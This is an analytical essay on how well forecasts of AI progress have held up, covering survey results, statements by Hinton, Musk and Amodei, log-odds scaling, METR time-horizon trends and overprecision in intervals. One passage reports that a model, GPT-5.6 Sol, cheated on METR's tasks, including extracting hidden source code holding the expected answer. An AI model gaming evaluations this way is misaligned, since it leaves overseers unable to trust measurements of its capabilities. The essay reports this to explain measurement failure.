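| Combined annualised revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, although these respondents expected faster progress than most people do. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which Epoch AI points out used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct total gives $19.2 billion, so a better starting figure would have closed only about $3 billion of the $14 billion gap.

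The median respondent expected the share of Americans who name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by roughly half. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought that job losses and fears about AI safety would alarm the public. This measure leaves out anyone who worries about AI but worries more about prices, however. According to a matching prediction market, *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, the result is a four-month average of Gallup polls. It amounts to about six people in a poll of 1,000.

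Forecasting OpenAI's risk ratings also meant predicting more than technology, because the company decides when to raise them. It raised three, and the median respondent had thought only one of those increases unlikely, the one from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many respondents doubted that AI could invent a new kind of threat. But a model could also be rated high if it could help someone with basic training create a known threat, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 probably met that condition. Some respondents may also have expected OpenAI to avoid a higher rating because of the scrutiny it would bring.

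### Hours of work done with AI

The standing panel LEAP has forecast the percentage of US work hours that generative AI will assist, as estimated by a survey such as the quarterly one in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). The median expert forecast was 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market on the same question.

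Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the share in November 2024 as about 4%, so the median expert expected almost no change in 2025. Todd reports that it reached 5.7%. If the share keeps rising by 1.7 percentage points a year, it will be about 9% in 2027, and if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will be 11–12%. Either would be above the experts' forecast.

This result is easy to confuse with those from the programming studies. An hour counts as assisted if the worker uses AI during it, whether or not AI saves any time. The programmers whom AI slowed down in METR's first trial would have added to the total of assisted hours.

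### Three dated claims

Prominent people's predictions often lose their qualifications when others repeat them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, by 2021, but added that it might take ten, until 2026.

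This was bad career advice. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His defence holds for part of the claim. AI can match radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as finding a particular abnormality in a scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and if AI makes scans cheaper to read, hospitals may order more of them. Hinton forecast how AI would do on one task, then gave advice about the whole profession without forecasting what would happen to radiologists' other work or to demand for scans.

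Elon Musk's claim was only about capability. In April 2024 he said that if AGI means AI smarter than the smartest human, it would come "probably next year, within two years". That December he called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. He gave no numerical probability and no test for whether AI had reached that level, and his April statement could be read as setting a deadline of April 2026.

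Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than every human by the end of 2025 was wrong in the ordinary sense of "smarter". By then, AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and beaten the expert standard on five machine-learning tasks, and a supporter of Musk could cite such results. But it still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld, and a system smarter than every human would not fail so often at routine office work. If "probably" meant at least 60%, the forecast earns a Brier penalty of at least 0.36.

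At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant, and the available figures for AI's share of code differ enormously.

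| What the figure counts | AI's share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic added to its own products and systems | over 80% | May 2026 |
| Changes that AI agents submitted at more than 700 software companies | 10.8% | March 2026 |
| Sets of changes on GitHub made by one tool, Claude Code | about 4% | February 2026 |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. The other two, from UA.News and METR, underestimate AI-written code because the GitHub figure covers a single tool and the company figure leaves out code that AI wrote but a person submitted. Even so, they are so far below 90% that the claim was almost certainly wrong for the software industry as a whole. It was much closer to true at Anthropic, which was still reporting only "over 80%" eight months after the deadline.

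Writing most of the code is also different from doing most of the work. Amodei said at the same event that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that this would make each researcher more than twice as productive, but far less than eight times, if the code was as good and as concise as before. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues dispute it.

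### Predictions that came a few years early

These claims are famous partly because they were bold, so they may not be typical. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, provides a more systematic record. Most editions since 2018 have made about ten predictions for the following year. The report grades its own predictions and publishes the reasons. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

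Predictions about industry scored 75%, those about research 63% and those about hardware 44%, with half credit for partly correct predictions. Predictions about investment and about geopolitics scored lowest, at 38% each, but there were only four of each, so one more success would have added 25 percentage points to either score. The predictions didn't include probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

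They say that most of their misses were about timing. In 2018 they predicted that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. That prediction counted as wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training one model, and this happened after the deadline.

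The format favours this kind of error, because a prediction that something unusual will happen within a year can be too early but not too late. One prediction was instead too pessimistic. The writers expected investment in humanoid robots to fade because the robots had not found a market, but investors kept spending.

### Whether the effects are missing or late

A common explanation for this record is that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how fast it will spread and change things. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that those who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, which makes the absence of faster growth, job losses and changes in daily life more puzzling. Epoch AI considers the AI Digest results largely consistent with a similar view, that AI has become more impressive about as fast as optimists expected but has become more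 useful at the pace sceptics expected. METR's first trial and the growth in radiologists' jobs also fit this explanation.

Todd instead thinks the leaders of AI companies were mostly right about what would happen but predicted it somewhat too early. Amodei takes much the same view of his own forecasts. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he wasn't sure he would have foreseen the direction it took in coding. An error of a year or two is small in a forecast for 2040 but very large in one for the next three to six months.

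Revenue is a problem for both explanations. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd also estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, so it placed most developments somewhat too early but revenue growth much too late. His own forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, is one of the few that may turn out too high.

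These companies could not have grown so quickly if businesses had been slow to adopt AI. The share of work hours that involve AI also rose faster than experts expected. So forecasters have not generally overestimated how fast AI spreads, though they have overestimated how soon its use would produce measurable results, such as faster work. A software company can pay for AI tools and use them every day, but release no more software until it finds a quicker way to review the code.

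Scale therefore explains part of Hanania's puzzle. Revenue of $100 billion is very large for two young companies, but it is only about a third of one percent of yearly US output, which is roughly $30 trillion. Revenue could double again without visibly affecting economic growth. It also measures what customers are willing to pay rather than how much they benefit, and METR's programmers showed that people can believe a tool is helping them when it isn't.

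Todd's explanation needs a limit on how late an event can be, or it could excuse any failed prediction. His rule of thumb is that a leader's six months means six to 18, which would give Amodei's 90% forecast until September 2026 to come true. Anthropic had come close by May, but software companies in general were still far from it in March. His forecast looks early for his own company and, so far, wrong for the others. The same allowance would give Hinton's five-year forecast until 2031, but that doesn't help a medical student who had to choose a speciality in 2016.

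Forecasters could make such disputes easier to settle by separating the two things they are predicting. Karger (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, treats economic forecasts about AI as joint forecasts of capability and diffusion, meaning how far its use spreads. In the simplest case,

$$P(\text{effect by a date}) = P(\text{AI is capable in time}) \times P(\text{people use it enough in time, if it is})$$

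Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 90% chance of being able to do most of an accountant's work by 2030 and, if it can, a 30% chance that enough firms will use it by then to reduce the number of accountants. Multiplying the two gives a 27% chance of job losses. Another forecaster could reach 27% by reversing the two numbers. If the job losses don't happen, both forecasters receive the same score, although one may have been right about the technology and the other about the firms.

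People who answered formal surveys also expected less change than the public debate suggests. Todd says that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none. The predictions that Hanania says have not come true were made mainly in speeches, essays and interviews, where nobody had to give a probability.

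## Why forecasts one or two years ahead are miscalibrated

Forecasts of AI can be well off even a year ahead, although forecasting next year's benchmark score looks much easier than forecasting AGI. The forecaster knows the current score, has some past data and will soon learn the answer. The AI Digest survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and its median forecast of AI companies' revenue was about half the true figure. Some of the error was bad luck, but much of it came from mistakes that a forecaster can look for in advance.

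### Starting from an old number

A forecast for next year is usually a current figure plus an expected gain, so any error in the current figure carries over into the forecast. AI results change so quickly that a figure can go out of date while a survey is still open. The AI Digest collected answers from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that o3 beat the early respondents' median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over.

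The organisers also told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent forecast 62%, a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given 72%, so the missing result may explain about half of the error.

The OpenAI figure in the revenue question dated from August 2024, so respondents could have projected growth over the 16 months to December 2025 instead of over a year. If the whole starting total of $4.7 billion dated from August, tripling it in a year would give $14 billion, but growth at the same rate over 16 months would give $20 billion.

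People who answered the survey after the o3 announcement had an advantage over those who answered before it, so the leaderboard also ranks the two groups separately. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo came 8th of the 138 early respondents but 41st overall. Late respondents made up two-thirds of the total but 33 of the 40 people ranked above him.

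Even the latest public score can be out of date, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. A METR investigation published in November 2026 identified three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outsider forecasting 2027 from published scores would have started from weaker models than Anthropic's staff were already using.

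Forecasters can avoid most of these errors by writing a date next to every starting figure, looking for newer results just before they answer, and projecting from the date of the figure instead of the date of the survey. Survey organisers could ask for the expected gain as well as the final score. If a newer result turned up, they could recalculate the forecast without guessing what respondents had been thinking.

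### Percentage points and log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress on a benchmark. Going from 2% to 4% adds as many points as going from 50% to 52%, but it doubles the number of problems solved. Todd says some of his forecasts were too low because he hadn't fully appreciated this. On the scale he now uses, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

Doubling can't continue above 50%, so a forecaster needs a scale that works near the top as well. The usual choice is log-odds. If *p* is the score as a fraction, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

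$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and a score of 50% has odds of 1 to 1. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed number. Here is an invented benchmark on which the odds quadruple every year:

| Year | Odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 49 | 2.0% | – |
| 1 | 4 to 49 | 7.5% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 16 to 49 | 24.6% | 17.1 |
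| 3 | 64 to 49 | 56.6% | 32.0 |
| 4 | 256 to 49 | 83.9% | 27.3 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 49 | 95.4% | 11.5 |

Progress is steady on the log-odds scale, but in percentage points it starts slowly, speeds up and then slows. A forecaster who expected each year's gain to equal the previous year's would be 12 points too low in year 2 and 5 points too high in year 4.

METR's statistical model of time horizons gives one reason to expect steady progress in log-odds. METR (2026) assumes that a system's chance *p* of completing a task depends on the time *t* that a person would need for it:

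$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

Here *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each time *h* doubles, the log-odds of success rise by the same amount on every task. If *β* is 1, a system with a one-hour horizon has an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Successive doublings of the horizon raise that chance to 20%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. Scores on a real benchmark rise more gradually because its tasks vary in difficulty, but they should still follow an S-shaped curve.

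FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale can matter. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The table extends the previous year's progress by another year, using two scores for the end of 2024.

| Score used for the end of 2024 | Same gain in percentage points | Same gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (best before o3) | 79% | 96% |
| 18.7% (o3, as Epoch AI measured it) | 63% | 67% |

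AI systems had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. The 96% forecast was only 2 points too high, but it depends on a score that was already out of date by the end of 2024. With the o3 score, the log-odds forecast is only 4 points higher than the straight-line one, and both are far too low. Switching to log-odds corrects one kind of error, but the forecast will still be wrong if the forecaster mismeasures the previous year's progress.

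A forecaster who uses log-odds also assumes that a score of 100% is possible. If a tenth of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 90%, so the forecaster should take the log of *p*/(0.9 − *p*) instead of *p*/(1 − *p*).

### Which trend to extend

Time horizons have no maximum, so forecasters usually project them by assuming a constant doubling time. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 320 minutes. If horizons double every *d* days, the longest horizon *T* days later will be

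$$h(T) = 320 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{T/d}$$

METR's estimate of *d* depends on how far back the data go, and the differences become very large over a year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

(The last column uses METR's unrounded doubling times.)

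The 196-day estimate uses the most data, and the 89-day estimate is the most recent but comes from the fewest models. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who helped introduce the measure in March 2025, reported a doubling time of about seven months but thought progress might have sped up in 2024.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Older models' horizons came out shorter on the new tasks, and newer models' horizons longer. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), varied the estimates of how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those estimates could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look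 twice as long doubles all the horizons without affecting how fast they grow.

Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) statistically analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 came from this easy range. But horizons kept growing beyond it, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 about nine months later, doubling roughly every four months. That rate comes from only two models, so it is very uncertain.

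Some people expect growth to level off, but past data can't show when. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Progress may also be slower on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. He says the 80% horizon on the company's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicted. Both trends could be accurate, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. A forecaster needs to know which kind of task the question is about.

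If she can't rule out any of the three doubling times, she should give each a weight and combine the distributions that follow from them:

$$P(\text{horizon} < x) = w_1P_1(x) + w_2P_2(x) + w_3P_3(x)$$

Suppose she weights the three equally. Suppose also that, if she knew the right doubling time, she would be 80% sure of forecasting the horizon to within a factor of two (with a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale). Her forecast for November 2026 would then be:

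| Method | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 131-day doubling time only | 37 hours | 18 to 74 hours |
| All three doubling times | 39 hours | 14 to 125 hours |

The medians are almost identical, but the second interval is much wider because it includes her doubt about the trend. Her beliefs imply only a 55% chance that the result will fall between 18 and 74 hours, so she would be badly overconfident if she published that range as an 80% interval, even though each of her three projections was reasonable.

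Drawing one trend line halfway between the fast and slow ones has the same drawback. Todd says many of his forecasts from early 2025 were about halfway between the slower long-run trend and the faster one since 2024, and that progress then followed the faster trend. He regards this as a mistake, but a median between the two was sensible for someone who thought either might continue. He needed an interval wide enough to include both, and the outcomes of two of his five formal forecasts fell outside the intervals he gave.

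### Twenty questions that count as two

A better way of training AI or a bigger training budget can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so questions about twenty benchmarks are not twenty independent tests of a forecaster's skill. Epoch AI found that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey were strongly correlated, perhaps because they all depend on the same underlying ability. If progress is unusually fast one year, a forecaster may forecast too low on most of the benchmarks for that one reason.

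A simple formula shows how much this matters. Count each result as 1 if it is above the forecaster's median and 0 if it is below. Let *σ*² be the variance of one such result, *n* the number of questions and *r* the average correlation between pairs of results. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

With independent questions, *r* is zero and the variance is simply *σ*²/*n*. The effective number of questions is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

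$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 contain about as much information about a forecaster's overall bias as two independent questions (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9).

| Number of questions | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

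Suppose that 16 of 20 results are above a forecaster's medians. If the questions were independent, an unbiased forecaster would see at least 16 results above her medians only about once in 170 attempts, so a critic could fairly say that she underestimates AI. If the questions had a correlation of 0.5, her count would be less than one standard deviation from the expected ten, and would be almost no evidence of bias. She may underestimate AI, or she may have forecast sensibly before an unusually fast year.

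Correlation also weakens evidence that a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose 16 of 20 results fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals, exactly the expected share. With an effective sample of two, a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain only 60% of results in the long run could easily get the same score. However, whether results fall inside their intervals is often less correlated than whether they exceed their medians. In a moderately fast year, for example, every result might be above its median but still inside its interval.

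The AI Digest respondents' errors on benchmarks at least went in both directions, but all five results came from the same year.

Forecasters' opinions are also correlated. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. By the same formula, averaging 100 forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 removes no more error than averaging two independent forecasts.

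A good test of calibration should therefore cover several years and subjects that don't all depend on the general pace of AI. An organiser could ask about robot sales, court cases and chip exports as well as benchmarks, and report the results separately for each year and subject. Forecasters can also account for correlation by first estimating how likely a fast or a slow year is, then forecasting each benchmark for both cases. This is especially important for questions such as "Will all five benchmarks exceed these levels?" If a forecaster gives each a 50% chance and treats them as independent, she will answer about 3%. If half the variance of each error comes from a cause that all five share, the right answer is about 17%.

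### When the measure fails before the deadline

A forecaster who predicts AI progress well may still get a bad score, or no score, because the test has changed or stopped working. Benchmarks often become too easy within a couple of years. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the differences between their scores were weak evidence of which model was better. Models may also have seen some of the questions during training. One study found that GPT-4 guessed a missing MMLU answer option 57% of the time.

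Sometimes the organisers change the test during the forecast period. Epoch AI notes that a major update to OSWorld in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web. Respondents who forecast 60% seem to have been almost 13 points too low, but part of that difference may come from the changes to the tasks.

OpenAI changed the categories in its risk ratings in April 2025, which made the survey's questions about them hard to resolve. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats ambiguous, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. The median forecast had been 30%, so including the question raises the average Brier score for the risk forecasts from a respectable 0.14 to 0.26.

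METR's time horizons became unreliable just as forecasters were relying on them most. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The three projections for November 2026 (19, 37 and 93 hours) are all above this limit, so METR's measurements may not show which was right.

Near the limit, small choices in the analysis can have odd effects. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as completed lowers it to 9 hours. A better record on easy tasks lowers the estimate because the fitted curve becomes steeper without those failures. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers the estimate to about 7 hours, mostly because of the model's high scores on a handful of machine-learning tasks.

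In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
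| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

Extending the three trends from Opus 4.5 to late June gives about 11, 17 and 28 hours. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is almost exactly on the slowest trend. If cheating counts as success, its result is more than nine times what the fastest trend projects. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust, and other evidence led it to believe the model was not far ahead of its best rivals.

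METR addressed the problem again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Question writers can prepare for such failures by specifying which version of the test counts, how to treat cheating and which other measure to use if the first one stops working. They should also say who decides in doubtful cases. Forecasters can then state separately the chance that the test will produce no usable result, so that readers don't mistake doubt about the test for doubt about AI.

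### Intervals that are too narrow

Psychologists use the term overprecision for intervals that are narrower than a person's knowledge justifies. Usually nobody can detect it until the results are in, but Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found a way to show it in advance. He had asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give a 90% interval for each answer. One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

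No possible result lies inside more than half of the readers' intervals, so at most half of the readers can be right. Suppose four people answer 50–70%, 60–80%, 85–95% and 90–99%. A result of 65% is inside the first two intervals and a result of 92% is inside the last two, but no result is inside three. Anyone who had no idea could have answered 0–100% and been sure of being right.

Carlini says respondents were similarly overconfident on the other questions. If their errors follow a bell curve, an interval that contains the result half the time must be made about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. However, these respondents were readers of a single website, and the AI Digest respondents gave intervals that were about the right width for benchmarks but too narrow for revenue. Intervals were optional in the AI Digest survey, so the respondents who gave them may have been more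 practised than the rest.

One cause of overprecision is treating measurements as exact. In a January note, a main contributor to METR's original paper wrote that many people overstate how precise the time horizons are (METR, 2026). Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the one-year projection is 37 hours starting from the estimate, but 20 or 84 hours starting from the ends of the interval.

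Forecasters can test a method on past data to see how wide its intervals should be. A forecaster in early 2025 who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 60 minutes and METR's seven-month doubling time would have projected about 150 minutes for November 2025. METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a little over twice as long. After an error that large in nine months, she would need a good reason to publish a one-year interval narrower than a factor of two in each direction. She would also need to test several periods, because one error could be unusually large or small.

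### Correcting for the last error

Forecasters whose predictions were too low naturally raise their next ones, sometimes too far, as the AI Digest respondents did on FrontierMath after o3. In May 2025, one forecaster, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, expected the FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable, but it reached only 40.7%. He believes he gave too much weight to o3's sudden gain.

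A simple case shows the cost of reacting too strongly. Suppose that yearly progress varies randomly around a steady average, with a standard deviation of *σ*. A forecaster who knows the average and always predicts it has a typical error of *σ*. If she predicts that each year will repeat the last, she adds last year's random variation to this year's, and her typical error becomes

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma^2} \approx 1.4\,\sigma$$

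Ignoring a lasting change also leads to forecast errors. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year for four years and then by 20 in the fifth. The five-year average is 12 points, so if the faster pace continues, a forecaster who uses the average will be 8 points too low the next year. After only one fast year, nobody can be sure whether it was random variation or the start of a faster trend.

Changing the weights on several trends is a good compromise. For example, the forecaster who gave equal weights to METR's three doubling times could change them after 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

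| Doubling time | Horizon expected by 8 May | Chance of at least 16 hours | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 10 hours | 17% | 33% | 15% |
| 131 days | 13 hours | 34% | 33% | 30% |
| 89 days | 19 hours | 64% | 33% | 56% |

She calculates the new weights by multiplying each trend's old weight by the probability of the result under that trend, then scaling the products to total 100%. The fastest trend now has more than half the weight, but she still takes the slower ones seriously. Measurements at this level are unreliable, so she could reasonably change the weights less.

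According to The Indian Express, METR estimated in November 2026 that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This change happened within the span of an ordinary one-year forecast, and few people had predicted it. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

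Forecasters whose predictions for 2026 were too low could be too high for 2027 if they now assume the faster pace will continue. The estimate of that pace covers only one company, uses that company's own index and includes unreleased models. Thezvi concedes that the acceleration is much less clear from public models alone. Progress could also slow if companies adopt the voluntary worldwide slowdown that Amodei has called for. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support the slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang oppose it.

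## Why audiences want one date and why speakers supply it

An honest AI timeline can cover several decades. The invented forecaster whose median was 2034 had an 80% interval from 2028 to 2075, which doesn't help a journalist write a headline or a minister plan a budget. A narrower answer is more useful if it is right, and audiences ask for one and many forecasters give it even though it is more likely to be wrong.

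### How people weigh accuracy against precision

People judge an error by the precision the speaker claimed. Yaniv and Foster (1990) illustrate this in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* with a man who arrives at 5:15. He seems later if he promised to come at 5:00 than if he promised to come "fivish". They also asked participants to imagine being a senator who gets quick estimates of federal education spending from two aides. One aide says $20–40 billion, the other says $18–20 billion, and the senator later learns that the true figure is $22.5 billion. The participants had to say which aide they would rather consult in future.

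*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked estimates. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw the estimates "140 to 150" and "50 to 300" and learned that the right answer was 159. About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the right answer.

Yaniv and Foster proposed a formula for such preferences. Let *t* be the true answer, *m* the middle of the range and *g* its width. The penalty is

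$$L = \frac{|t-m|}{g} + \alpha \ln g$$

and people prefer the estimate with the lower penalty. The first term is the error relative to the precision claimed, and the second is the cost of being vague. The number *α* sets how much vagueness matters, and Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give Yaniv and Foster's value as 0.74. For the United Nations question, the penalty is 3.1 for "140 to 150" and 4.1 for "50 to 300", which agrees with what most participants chose.

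The same formula applies to answers given at the end of 2026 about when AI will reach a milestone. "2030" is one year wide, "2028 to 2040" is 13 years wide and "some time this century" is 74 years wide.

| Year of arrival | "2030" | "2028 to 2040" | "Some time this century" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 2032 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 2036 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 2045 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
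| 2060 | 30.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

If the milestone arrives in 2045, the forecast "2028 to 2040" is wrong but has a lower penalty than "some time this century", which is correct. The vaguer forecast has the lower penalty only if the milestone arrives in 2053 or later.

Suppose the forecaster with the 2034 median has to choose one of these three answers. She thinks the milestone has a 9% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 66% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2040. The answer "2030" has the lowest penalty if the milestone arrives from 2028 to 2032, which she thinks is 40% likely. The range has the lowest penalty about 43% of the time. An audience that judges as the formula predicts would therefore prefer the single date almost as often as the range, although the range is about seven times as likely to be right. The single date is still risky, because each extra year of error adds a full point to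 its penalty.

These penalties apply only once people know the answer. Until then, they can judge a forecast only by its width, and "2030" does best, with a penalty of 0, compared with 1.9 and 3.2 for the other two.

The formula is a rough guide at best. Isengildina and Mattos object that Yaniv and Foster chose it subjectively instead of deriving it from data. In their small experiment, 39 students said how much they would pay for forecasts of a share price. The students would pay about $4 more for a range that contained the final price, and about $2.50 less for each extra dollar of width. The formula has no bonus for being right. If the forecast is "2028 to 2040", it scores arrival in 2041 as hardly worse than arrival in 2040, but many people would call 2041 a miss and 2040 a success. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) makes the same point about temperature forecasts.

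People may also want the wrong kind of single date. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) argues that people care more about whether a prediction is right than about how wrong it is on average. Someone with that preference should ask for the mode, the single most likely date, although the invented forecaster's median would more often be closer to the truth.

### A decision that doesn't need a date

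The demand for a date is partly reasonable. A student has to choose a course this year, a firm has to sign or refuse a lease, and a legislature has to pass a budget. They can't wait for forecasters to agree, and "it's very uncertain" doesn't help them decide. But they may need a probability more than a date.

Suppose a legislature expects a certain AI milestone to put many people out of work. It has already passed a permanent support scheme, which will start in January 2032. For $40 million it could also set up a temporary scheme to cover the years before then. If the milestone arrives before 2032 and there is no temporary scheme, the damage will cost $200 million. If the milestone arrives later, the $40 million will have been wasted.

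Let *p* be the chance that the milestone arrives before 2032. The temporary scheme is worth buying if the expected damage is greater than the cost:

$$p \times 200 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad p > 20\%$$

Here is the advice that three invented forecasters should give. The first is the one whose median was 2034.

| Forecaster | Median date | Chance before 2032 | Expected damage without the scheme | Advice |
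|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2034 | 38% | $76 million | Buy |
| Second | 2034 | 5% | $10 million | Don't buy |
| Third | 2050 | 25% | $50 million | Buy |

The first two forecasters would give a newspaper the same date but should give the legislature opposite advice. The third agrees with the first about what to do but would name a year 16 years later. The legislature should ask for the chance of arrival before 2032, because an answer to "When will it arrive?" won't settle what it should do.

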